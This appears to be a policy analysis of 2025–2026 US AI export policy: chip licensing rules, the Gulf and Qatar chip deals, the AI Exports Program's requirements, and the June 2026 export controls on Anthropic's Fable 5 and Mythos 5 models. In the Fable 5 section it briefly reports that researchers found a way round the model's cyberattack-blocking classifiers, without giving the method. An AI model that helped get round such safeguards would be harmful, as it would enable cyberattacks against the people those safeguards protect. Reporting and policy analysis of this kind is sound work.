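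The call does not include the toolkit, which is a pity because it would have given buyers their own evidence at fairly little cost to the sellers. IFP says openly that the toolkit was meant to build trust in American models over their competitors. But a buyer with a good set of tests could also run them on a Chinese model, and the results might not always favor the American ones.

### Sorting the requirements

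The five tests from the previous section divide the main requirements fairly cleanly. The table leaves out the test on evidence and review because the result is the same for every requirement. Commerce cites no evidence for any of them, and a rejected consortium can resubmit but cannot appeal.

| Requirement | What it depends on | Could a Chinese company pass by changing its conduct? | Would an equally risky American company fail? | Would a narrower rule do? |
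|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% American hardware content | Place of manufacture | Partly, by manufacturing in the United States | Only if it manufactured abroad | Yes, if the aim is security |
| Disclosure of Chinese hardware | Supplier's nationality | No, but disclosure does not exclude it | No | Already narrow |
| 51% American ownership of models | Ownership | No | No | Yes, if the aim is safety or security |
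| Ban on Chinese open-weight models | Developer's nationality | No | No | Yes, for most uses |
| Bar on Chinese members, subcontractors and local partners | Nationality and ownership | No | No | Yes, for less sensitive work |
| Privacy and cybersecurity measures | Conduct | Yes, if the other rules let it apply | Possibly, but there is no fixed minimum | Already narrow |
| Export-control compliance plan | Conduct and the customer's identity | Yes, if the other rules let it apply | Possibly | Already narrow |

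The last two are security conditions, though rather loose ones. The 51% rules are mostly commercial. They disadvantage a Korean chip factory and a Canadian model developer, though no one suspects either of working for the Chinese government.

Security seems to justify only part of the bar on Chinese participants. A foreign intelligence service would like to recruit a maintenance contractor with keys to the server room, so a government has a decent security reason to care who owns the contractor. That reason is much weaker for a firm that labels photographs of crops. Commerce applies the same rule to both, which is broader than security seems to require, and the extra breadth serves the order's aim of moving business away from Chinese companies. The ban on Chinese open-weight models also overreaches, because it applies whatever the model is for.

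### What binds the buyer

Almost all the requirements in the call apply to the seller. Commerce imposes alignment conditions on the companies in a consortium and on their local partners, but not on the country that buys from them. A foreign ministry that buys a designated package does not have to remove Huawei equipment, stop using a Chinese model or promise anything about its next purchase. It can also buy only part of the stack.

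The requirements still affect the buyer. It cannot get a Chinese model as part of the package and would have to install one separately. The local firm it trusts most may be excluded because of its shareholders. And although the buyer is free to choose at the start, it may find the package hard to leave later, as advocates of the programme hope. In Just Security's *It’s Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, the Carnegie scholars Winter-Levy and Tawil list among the theoretical strengths of pre-set packages that they lock customers in and make a later switch to Chinese vendors less likely. IFP similarly recommends cloud services partly for their "stickiness", since they tie American companies' revenue to long-term dependence on American infrastructure.

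In April 2026 Simpson Thacher warned of a more direct risk, that Washington might persuade other countries to adopt similar restrictions, or might make a break with Chinese AI companies a condition of chip licences. Either step would turn a rule for American sellers into one for foreign buyers. The call imposes no such rule on buyers, and an American company that dislikes the programme's terms can still export outside it.

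### The argument over the design

American officials argue that whole stacks are easier to buy. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, has said that governments in the Global South often struggle to navigate the American technology industry, while Chinese companies sell simple turnkey packages. He also told Asian and Pacific governments in August 2025 that Washington wanted them to have "AI sovereignty". These two messages are more compatible than critics sometimes allow, because a small country with few engineers may get more control over its public services from a working system than from a free choice among parts it cannot assemble.

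Winter-Levy and Tawil accept the strategic logic, including the aim of reaching contested markets before China does, but they think the call for proposals is too vague to achieve it. Commerce names no priority countries, never defines the national interest and explains its four considerations in fewer than 70 words. Companies will naturally propose the deals they already wanted. The first project the government marketed under the programme was a data centre in South Korea, a close ally where American vendors were already well established. Winter-Levy and Tawil would have applicants name the specific obstacle blocking a deal and explain how federal help would remove it.

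In *An AI Exports Program Without a Map*, the blogger consensusdrift makes a similar complaint but allows that Commerce may be building a catalogue of products first and choosing countries later. Commerce also has a diplomatic reason not to publish a list of contested states, since each government on it would learn that Washington regarded it as a prize. Commerce could answer most of the criticism without such a list by giving applicants the test that Winter-Levy and Tawil suggest.

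Their other worry is sovereignty. Many governments want American technology without looking dependent on Washington, and a package with federal branding makes that harder. France faced years of controversy over possible American access after putting its national health data on Microsoft's cloud, even though no federal export programme was involved, and it eventually moved to a domestic vendor. IFP shares this concern and advises officials to talk less about American "dominance" abroad and more about what a hospital or bank can do with the product.

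IFP commented before the call came out, and Commerce seems to have met some of its requests. Cloud services qualify, as IFP had asked. It wanted the government to concentrate on contested markets, and proposals for those markets now have a stronger case. It also wanted American companies not to have to form consortia. Commerce kept the word "consortium" but set no minimum number of members, so a company that can lead in all five layers could apparently apply alone. Smaller companies with one good product gain little from this, and the on-demand track should suit them better.

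Commerce followed less of IFP's advice on security. IFP wanted baseline measures for any package that gives foreigners direct access to large amounts of computing power, including customer checks, records of how the chips are used and regular compliance reports. Riskier destinations might also need technology that verifies where the chips are. Commerce instead asks each consortium to describe its own security measures and compliance programme. This spares a clinic's diagnostic tool from rules meant for a giant data centre, but buyers and competitors don't know how much protection is enough.

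The administration says it wants allies to build on American technology, but IAPS points out that a full-stack package, which runs from chips to finished applications, leaves them little to build. IAPS also gives the best security argument for bundling. If American chips run only American models, for applications agreed in advance, there is far less risk that someone will divert the chips or use them against American interests.

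The security argument for bundling depends on the buyer taking the layers together and keeping to the agreed uses. The Commerce Department lets buyers take single layers from the menu, and its on-demand track does not require a full stack. Both choices make the programme more attractive to a country that wants to keep its options open, but they give up some of the security that bundling might have provided. To control what happens to the chips after such a sale, Washington has to rely on the export licence.

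## Licences and agreements for AI chips and data centres

American licensing of AI chips has changed direction twice since January 2025. The Biden administration issued a single worldwide rule just before leaving office. The Trump administration dropped it and dealt with Gulf governments one at a time, then in November 2026 issued a general rule about where the chips go and who uses them. Officials justified every version as a way to keep computing power from China. The versions differed in how much a buyer's access to chips depended on the security of its data centre, and how much on its nationality or its government's relations with Washington.

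### A cap for most of the world

The Bureau of Industry and Security published the AI Diffusion Rule on 15 January 2025, five days before the change of president. The rule's main novelty was the middle of its three tiers, which covered the hundred or more countries between the eighteen favoured allies, such as Britain and Japan, and the arms-embargoed states. This tier included Poland, Israel, Singapore, India and the Gulf states.

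Each of these countries could import chips totalling 790 million units of *total processing performance* (TPP) by the end of 2027, equivalent to about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100s. TPP is the measure of chip speed in American export rules. A buyer could get up to about 1,700 H100s a year without using any of its country's allowance, which was plenty for a university but far too few for a national data centre.

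A company could avoid the cap by showing that its data centres were secure, which meant meeting federal cybersecurity standards, protecting its buildings, vetting its staff and reporting on its chips. American and allied companies that qualified could build across the middle tier, provided they kept no more than 7% of their AI computing power in any one middle-tier country. American companies also had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States. A company based in the middle tier could qualify too, but only for one country at a time and up to a separate limit.

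These standards were security conditions that a Singaporean company could meet by its own efforts, but no company could change its country's tier. A government could double its country's cap only by signing an agreement that aligned its export controls, technology security and clean energy policies with American ones. This was a mild alignment condition, and it was in the same rule as the guards and the cybersecurity standards.

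The rule also covered the trained parameters of closed models that had taken more than 10²⁶ calculations to train, a level that few if any models had reached at the time. A developer would have needed a licence to send these parameters to most countries. The rule exempted open-weight models, since anyone could already download them.

### Why the Trump administration dropped it

The bureau announced on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, that it would not enforce the rule. It said the requirements would burden American companies and damage relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) also mentions protests from industry and from American partners and allies. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, had objected that countries in the middle tier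 would turn to China for what the United States rationed.

The complaint about status was fair, since it is hard to name a security reason for ranking Poland, a NATO ally, below Ireland, which is not in NATO. But the rule was better than its successors in one respect, because every government knew its limit and every company could read what it had to do to exceed it.

The rule stayed in the regulations for eighteen months after the announcement, though the bureau declined to enforce it. Morrison Foerster describes confusion over which parts still applied, because some of them had written older guidance into the regulations. A November 2026 rule removed most of the earlier rule, including the control on model parameters. By then, Commerce had required Anthropic to obtain a licence for two specific models.

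### The Gulf agreements

President Trump was visiting the Gulf the week the bureau dropped the Diffusion Rule. Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) had needed licences for advanced chips since 2023, so Washington could already use those licences to bargain with them.

By then one buyer, the Abu Dhabi AI company G42, had said it was cutting its ties to Chinese technology. G42, whose chairman is the UAE's national security adviser, had used Huawei equipment and invested in Chinese technology firms, and members of Congress suspected it of passing American technology to China. In December 2023 its chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times that G42 was phasing out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both sides. Two months later its investment arm said it had sold its Chinese holdings, which had included shares in ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. In April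 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 and took a seat on its board, with security assurances to the American and UAE governments.

Security concerns could explain why G42 removed Huawei equipment. They make it much harder to explain why G42 sold its shares in ByteDance, because a minority shareholding does not give anyone access to servers. Perhaps American officials worried about the personal relationships that come with investments. The simpler explanation, which Xiao more or less gave himself, is that G42 had to show it was aligned with the United States rather than China.

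The UAE's agreement with the United States followed in May 2025. It provided for a five-gigawatt campus of data centres in Abu Dhabi. Press reports at the time put the supply at up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, a fifth of them for G42 and the rest for American companies. The UAE promised to bring its national security regulations closer to American ones, with strong protections against diversion. In exchange for access, it also promised to finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as its own, which does nothing for security.

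The licences came later, in November 2025, when the US Commerce Department approved the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips for G42 and the same number for Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company. Both companies had to meet security and reporting requirements. G42's approval came almost two years after it had announced its break with Chinese hardware, including Huawei's.

On 23 November 2026, the U.S. Department of Commerce agreed to authorise up to 300,000 advanced chips for Qatar through 2028 (*Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar*, 2026). Up to 100,000 are for QAI, the national AI company, and up to 200,000 are for data centres in Qatar that American companies operate. The deal includes requirements on physical access, remote access and customer checks, and the Bureau of Industry and Security will monitor compliance. The announcement does not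 mention any requirement to drop Chinese suppliers or to test the models that will run on the chips.

Even if Qatar bought nothing newer than H100s, 300,000 chips would be six times the basic cap that the Diffusion Rule would have set for it. This comparison overstates the difference a little, because companies that passed the rule's security checks could have exceeded the cap. So the Trump administration was willing to send far more chips to a middle-tier country, provided it could settle the terms in private and most of the chips went to American operators.

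Reserving two thirds of the chips for American operators, like the exemption for American companies in the November rule, could serve security or commerce. On the announced terms, a Japanese operator with the same guards and customer checks could not have a share of the 200,000 chips, which suggests a commercial motive. The department also cites Qatar's promise of an economic partnership worth at least $1.2 trillion and an American trade surplus with the country, neither of which affects the risk of chip theft.

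### How the November 2026 rule reaches rented chips

The general rules let Chinese companies rent chips abroad that they could not buy, and agreements with particular governments did not close this gap. The Bureau of Industry and Security advised in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that supplying computing power through the cloud was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*.

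The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 narrows the gap by requiring a licence for the chips in data centres that serve large customers from China and the other listed countries. It does not declare cloud service an export. A customer's ultimate parent counts, so a Chinese firm cannot avoid the rule by renting through a Singaporean subsidiary. The rule also covers chips built into foreign-made servers. Many American export rules ignore a small amount of American content in a foreign product, but Morrison Foerster points out that this one does not.

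Officials will review applications case by case, which is less strict than a presumption of refusal. The Bureau of Industry and Security justifies the control by citing the harm that hostile actors could do with advanced models, including help with weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage and disinformation. It exempts "commercial recommender systems", which pick videos or products for users, because it does not think they pose the same threat.

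The exemption is sensible in principle, because it shows that the bureau can distinguish between uses and it spares a great deal of ordinary business. It is awkward to apply because the chips that rank videos can also train a language model. Someone has to check what the customer is doing with them, and the data centre's operator may be able to see only how hard the chips are working.

Chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil require a separate licence, and the Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. The exemption for American companies depends on monthly reports, according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

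The rule also affects companies that design chips. Factories and packaging firms must presume that certain advanced chips are restricted AI chips unless someone shows otherwise, and designers in countries that need a licence now have fewer ways to do so. A Malaysian start-up may therefore find it harder to get a new design manufactured, even if it buys nothing from Nvidia.

### How low the threshold is

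The control on data centres applies above 12,000,000 units of TPP. To find a chip's TPP, one multiplies the number of operations it can do each second, in trillions, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 can do about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers:

1,979 × 8 = 15,832 TPP

12,000,000 / 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

The same sum gives very different numbers for other Nvidia chips.

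| Chip | Announced | TPP per chip | Chips needed to reach the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2020 | 4,992 | about 2,404 |
| H100 | 2022 | 15,832 | about 758 |
| B200 | 2024 | about 36,000 | about 333 |

This is a small amount of computing power by current standards. With their servers, 758 H100s draw roughly one megawatt, so renting Chinese companies about 1% of the capacity of a 100-megawatt data centre full of H100s would cross the threshold.

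A set of 758 chips could still do useful work. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million hours of chip time to train its V3 model in 2024, on a version of the H100 that Nvidia had made for China. At that rate, 758 chips would need five months to train the same model. They would be too slow for a much bigger project. Working at 40% of their top speed, they would take more than five years to do the 10²⁶ calculations that the Diffusion Rule used to mark out the most advanced models. The chip threshold therefore covers customers well below the frontier, presumably because the bureau also wants to limit how many copies of a finished model a Chinese company can run.

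The bureau counts a customer's chips across "linked data centres", which share work and data over a network as if they were one. An operator therefore cannot get under the limit by splitting a customer's chips between linked sites. If a Chinese company rents 400 H100s in Johor and 400 in Bangkok, and the two sites are linked, the total is 800 and the operator needs a licence. If the sites are not linked, they are counted separately and neither reaches the threshold.

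That distinction suits training, because chips that train one model together have to exchange data constantly. It works much less well for running models, because a company could answer its users' questions from ten unconnected sites with 700 chips each without exceeding the threshold at any of them. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider whether to separate the computing power that serves Chinese customers from the rest.

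### The evidence of diversion

Diversion is a real problem. Epoch AI's low estimate is that 290,000 H100 equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, nearly as many chips as Qatar has been promised. The evidence about particular countries and companies is less complete.

The best-known case is Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and built data centres across South-East Asia. American investigators are examining whether it helped customers evade export controls. *S'pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use* (Tham, 2026) reports that the bureau inspected Megaspeed's goods and documents in Singapore in June 2025, with the local authorities' help. In February 2025, Singapore's police and customs had begun their own investigation into whether several companies made false declarations when buying servers. Malaysia is investigating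 Megaspeed's local unit. The company denies the allegations, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026).

Smuggling chips to Shenzhen under a false label was already illegal under American law before the new rule. Renting computing power to Alibaba or ByteDance from a data centre in Malaysia was legal until then, according to *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* (Garekar, 2026). The bureau seems to take a stricter view of some past arrangements, though Morrison Foerster calls its assertions about them contestable. If Garekar is right, much of what officials now want to stop was lawful, and is therefore a poor reason to accuse a country of tolerating evasion. It can still be harmful, because a model trained on rented chips is as capable as one trained on smuggled chips.

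Sales figures do not always show where chips are used. Singapore accounted for 22% of Nvidia's revenue from chip sales in 2025, but only 1% of the chips are in use there. Most chips recorded as sales to Singapore never enter the country, because companies book the purchase there and have the goods sent elsewhere. Some of those chips may well be diverted, but the 22% figure is not evidence of that.

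There is hardly any published justification for Brazil's place on the list. The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026) criticises the rule for not explaining it, and suggests that the most likely reason is a project in the port of Pecém. Souza's *Data center no Brasil* points to the same state, Ceará, where ByteDance has a data centre project.

If that is the reason, it seems inconsistent with the rest of the rule. A data centre used only to choose videos for TikTok users would fall under the exemption for recommender systems, because the bureau does not consider that use dangerous. Yet chips for the same data centre would still seem to need a licence, only because it is in Brazil.

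### Headquarters as a measure of risk

The control on data centres and the country licences do differently on the five tests for telling safety and security from geopolitical alignment.

The control on data centres depends on who the customer is, but so does the danger it addresses. The United States already restricts sales of the chips to large Chinese customers, and that restriction would achieve little if they could rent the same chips in another country. The control on data centres also applies to American companies, because the exclusion for firms with American headquarters covers only the country licences. An American cloud company in Johor therefore needs permission to serve large Chinese customers, just as a Malaysian one does.

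This equal treatment has an important limit. The control covers overseas data centres, so it appears not to apply to a Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia. American officials can monitor a data centre in Virginia more easily than one abroad, and can cut off a customer faster. But a model trained there would be just as useful to the Chinese army, and an operator in Johor could reasonably ask why its American competitors may sell its customers a service that it may not.

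The country licences are harder to defend as they stand. An American company's data centre in Singapore can receive new chips on the basis of monthly reports, while a Singaporean company's data centre with identical guards, records and customers has to wait for officials in Washington to approve them. Garekar describes the result as a two-tier environment that favours Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

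The bureau could get much of the same protection from a foreign operator that agreed to monthly reports and inspections, though American companies may be easier to punish. A rule that offered the exclusion to every operator that accepted those terms would be narrower and would reward good conduct. Despite its faults, the Diffusion Rule offered foreign companies a similar route.

Singapore's place on the list suggests that the country licences are not mainly a reward for siding with the United States. Singapore signed up to Pax Silica, the State Department's AI supply chain initiative, and had already let American inspectors into Megaspeed. Nor can a local company avoid the licence requirement by breaking with China. A Singaporean operator that dropped every Chinese customer would satisfy the control on data centres but still need a licence for its next shipment.

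The country licences are therefore a poor fit for an alignment condition, which offers something in return for taking a side. They look more like a security measure that also gives American companies a commercial advantage. Officials could still consider loyalty when they decide on individual applications, since "case by case" gives them wide discretion. Outsiders won't be able to tell whether they do until there is a record of decisions.

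The way the rule was made also leaves its purpose unclear. The bureau states in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations quoted by Stan had never seen the bureau issue a rule it had not written. The bureau says the rule is meant to prevent circumvention. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed it for the same reason, but added in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that it would "help protect America's lead in the AI race". He evidently saw no conflict between the two aims, and there need not be one, because a rule that keeps chips from the Chinese army will usually slow Chinese companies as well.

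The rule does poorly on evidence and review. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Commerce issued it without prior notice or comment. Commerce may have had a good reason for haste, since advance warning would have given Chinese customers months to rent what they could. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, but the licences are already required, and the five governments had no chance to dispute the description of their countries as diversion risks before the rule became law.

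### What the listed governments want

Singapore has offered to help the United States check. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said the government does not enforce other countries' export controls but would act against companies that use Singapore to get round them. He thought the effect on goods passing through could be managed and was more concerned about chips for companies operating in the country. On 17 November the two governments agreed to work on practical arrangements for what they call "trusted access". But Singapore's home affairs ministry has complained that American investigators did little to help its inquiries despite repeated requests, especially over Super Micro, an American server supplier with an office in Singapore.

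Malaysia has more at stake. Mustaffa (2026), in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*, puts investment in data centres and cloud computing at 123.5 billion ringgit in the first nine months of 2026, and warns that projects relying on Chinese demand are at risk. The government was already considering a law to monitor data centres and their chip use before the rule came out, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). Trade Minister Johari Abdul Ghani has told operators to comply and plans to brief all 117 approved projects once the requirements are clear. But he said Malaysia had received no evidence of tenants re-exporting chips, and wants to see names and shipping manifests before he acts against anyone. His request is reasonable, since the government he is asking threatens import restrictions on countries that tolerate evasion.

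On 1 December, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament that Malaysia would accept American conditions on American companies but would not stop Chinese or other firms from investing and making chips for their own markets, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). He said American companies could send their Malaysian-made chips only to the United States. The November rule contains no such broad restriction and is mainly about chips going into data centres, so he may have had a separate negotiation in mind.

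Indonesia's communications minister, Meutya Hafid, has prepared three measures in response to US export controls on AI chips, according to Antara News' *Indonesia prepares 3 measures to address US AI chip export controls* (2026). A few days later, Antara News' *US ready to build secure AI export framework with Indonesia* (2026) reported that Washington was ready to arrange cooperation on secure exports.

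Brazil's government is still working out the effect of the US restriction, according to *Governo Lula avalia impacto de restrição dos EUA* (Jornal de Brasília, 2026). *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil* (Queiroz, 2026) reports that the licences could delay a public supercomputer that the government plans to buy, as well as private data centres that it encourages through the Redata programme. The rule is not an embargo, as Queiroz stresses, but the US government now has to approve the chips for the public supercomputer.

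The talks with Singapore and Indonesia suggest that Washington may again decide access to chips country by country, as it did in the Gulf. Singapore can offer inspectors and a good customs service but cannot easily offer $1.2 trillion, and it would be regrettable if money proved more effective than those safeguards in securing chips.

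## Access to frontier models and the role of government evaluations

A chip has to cross a border to reach a foreign buyer, but a closed model stays on its developer's servers and customers use it over the internet. The American government has required a licence for that kind of access only once, in June 2026, when officials were worried about what a model could do. The case is therefore the closest so far to a test of whether the government will restrict an American system for safety reasons.

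### Eighteen days in June

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the general public with *classifiers*, smaller AI systems that block requests resembling preparation for a cyberattack. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to trusted organisations in Project Glasswing, its programme for cyber defenders. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts.

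Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way round some of Fable 5's safeguards. Their report reached the government, and on the afternoon of 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter. The company now needed a licence to give any foreign person access to either model, even one who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone within hours.

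Two weeks later, on 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, quotes its main provision, which lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of "trusted partners" and for the foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that all the partners were American. The letter did not cover Fable 5, so for four days selected organisations could use Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, while nobody could use the safer Fable 5. The arrangement had some logic, because officials knew who the selected users were.

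Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, Anthropic promised in exchange to watch for and address security risks, help write standards for later models, and tell the government about malicious activity. The company had also trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but stops harmless requests more often.

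Fable 5 became available again worldwide on 1 July. Mythos 5, the less restricted version, was at first available again only to American organisations, while Anthropic "coordinated" with the US government over partners abroad. Foreigners no longer needed a licence to use Mythos 5, but they still had to wait for Anthropic and the government to reach an understanding.

### A dangerous capability and a rule about nationality

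In the government's account, set out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), the export controls were a reluctant last resort. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that a partner trusted by both sides had demonstrated the bypass, that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that the company had refused. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the warning. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, later said the curbs were meant to keep infrastructure safe (Seth, 2026, *Anthropic, China and why Pax Silica architect thinks the US can keep*).

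Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and gave attackers nothing new. In its own tests, several less capable models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, found the same flaws. If that is right, the order took little away from hackers, who could have used another model. The government did not publish its evidence when it acted, so outsiders had to choose between the two accounts largely on trust.

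Even if the government was right about the danger, nationality was a poor way to limit it. Under the letter as written, an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5 when a Canadian hospital's security team could not. Allies were treated no better than China, and the European Union lost access to Mythos within days of Anthropic offering it in early June, after weeks of negotiation. The order also applied to foreign safety institutes, including Britain's, which had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the release.

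Officials may have wanted to give American defenders a head start. One told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, which might take a few weeks (Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026)). That is a coherent security reason for giving Americans access first, but a weak one for treating British and Chinese users alike.

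The choice of legal tool seems to explain the restriction on foreigners better than a belief that foreigners were the danger. Commerce can license exports, but it has no comparable power to make an American company withdraw a product at home. Requiring a licence for every foreigner was the closest it could come to a recall. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones, so the requirement led it to withdraw the product for everyone. The second letter fits this explanation because it gave access to foreign employees of approved organisations, which officials would probably not have done if they had thought foreigners were the danger.

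If so, the June order was not an alignment condition, since no ally could have regained access by aligning more closely with Washington. It was also a poor safety condition, because it set no standard that Anthropic or anyone else could meet. The remedy was much closer to a safety condition, because each of the company's commitments concerned its conduct and none mentioned nationality.

It is unclear how much test results influenced the decision to lift the controls. Anthropic reports that CAISI, the testing centre within the Commerce Department, examined both the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. If CAISI already considered the old safeguards strong, the new classifier can explain only part of the reversal. The rest was presumably due to Anthropic's promises and two weeks of negotiation. Lutnick said that his department had worked with the company to "analyze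 and approve" Fable 5 (Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026)), but he did not say what a model had to do to be approved.

The government was already in a dispute with Anthropic when it issued the export order, which weakens the credit it would normally earn for putting safety first by restricting one of its own leading companies. The Department of War had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk earlier in the year, the two were in court over the label, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export order. Rozenshtein adds that the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on models with comparable abilities.

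OpenAI's experience that month counts against the theory that officials were only punishing Anthropic. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that OpenAI agreed to a government request to limit its new GPT-5.6 models to vetted partners. Anthropic received an order after refusing a request, so the difference in treatment is consistent with Sacks's account. Still, some officials seem to value the power for its own sake. In October, the Pentagon official Emil Michael argued that export controls could keep AI companies in line (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*).

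### Whether the law allowed it

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a licence for exports it could previously make without one. The letter takes effect at once and requires no public consultation. Commerce had often sent such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) argues that the method was familiar but the breadth of this letter was unprecedented, since it covered every foreign national.

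*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, describes the two legal grounds the government relied on. The first was a power in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second was a regulation on items that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking ability gave officials a factual basis for worrying about those services, but finds no precedent for using these grounds to require licences for users in every country.

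The harder legal problem is whether using a model over the internet counts as an export at all. Rozenshtein distinguishes three things that Commerce might have meant to control:

- **The model's parameters** are the easiest to call technology, but ordinary users never receive them. A control on parameters would mainly have affected Anthropic's foreign employees, including some of the researchers needed to fix the safeguards.
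- **Dangerous outputs**, such as working attack code, might count as controlled technical information. A ban on all foreign use would then be justified only if Anthropic's filters could not stop such outputs, which was the very point in dispute.
- **Any use of the model** is what the letter appeared to cover, and has the weakest support in past practice, given Commerce's long-standing advice that cloud services were not exports.

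The House of Representatives evidently saw a gap in the law too, since in January 2026 it passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access. Rozenshtein, who wrote three days after the order without knowing its stated grounds, called the legal authority for it plausible, while Mayer Brown, which knew the grounds, was more doubtful. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, asked a court to strike down the order, and the case was still pending when Commerce lifted the controls.

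The bureau's November rule on data centres was more cautious, controlling the chips rather than the cloud service. The June theory may therefore remain an exception, although Commerce has shown itself willing to use it.

The government could also have based a rule on capability. Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce could identify the technical features that concern it and publish them in a temporary category of the export-control list. Every developer would then know the limit. Anthropic says it wants the government to be able to block unsafe models through a process set out in statute and based on technical facts, so the company objected mainly to how officials used that power.

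### How allies reacted

The order dominated the discussion of AI at the G7 summit in France the following week. President Emmanuel Macron called it a "good thing" that American officials recognised the dangers of advanced models, but criticised the response as "strictly nationalist", according to Newsday (2026). He warned that American AI companies could lose value if customers thought their access could be switched on and off, and promised more money for French AI in case cooperation failed. Bloomberg Government's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026) reports that he also explored giving allies access through "trusted partners".

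Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, an economics think tank, thought the damage would spread beyond Anthropic because customers would now see a risk that the government might also cut off access to future models from OpenAI and Google (Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026)). Unlike a standard, a private letter that takes effect the same evening gives buyers no chance to plan, which is a problem for any safety condition that the United States might want other countries to accept.

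In Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026), Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump administration on AI, said the order showed that decision-makers no longer cared about the strategy behind the AI export programme. The programme has fared better than that suggests, since the Commerce Department named 33 packages in November. But he was right that the two policies conflict, because a ministry that buys an American package gets no promise that the best models in it will remain available.

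Brookings' *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes* argues that the order branded allies as adversaries. The law professor Christakis disagrees in *The Anthropic episode*. He accepts that the order may have been misguided or disproportionate, but does not think it was a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe. Christakis is probably right about the intention, given that the order affected so many people, including Americans. But European governments would have lost access to the models whatever the intention, so it is reasonable for them to plan around what Washington can do.

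In CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, William Reinsch, a former head of American export controls, describes the dilemma as an old one. He recalls that strict controls on satellites, encryption and night-vision equipment encouraged foreign buyers to find or develop alternatives, while loose controls let technology leak to rivals. He does not think a technical fix would permanently resolve the dilemma, since nobody has yet built a safeguard that cannot fail. His examples are evidence against cutting off allies for long, but they are less relevant to a pause of a few weeks while a company repairs a flaw.

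### Review before release

Ten days before the letter to Anthropic, President Trump had ordered federal agencies to design a gentler procedure, in which developers would let the government examine their most advanced models before release. The instruction came in Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The agencies had until 1 August, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026).

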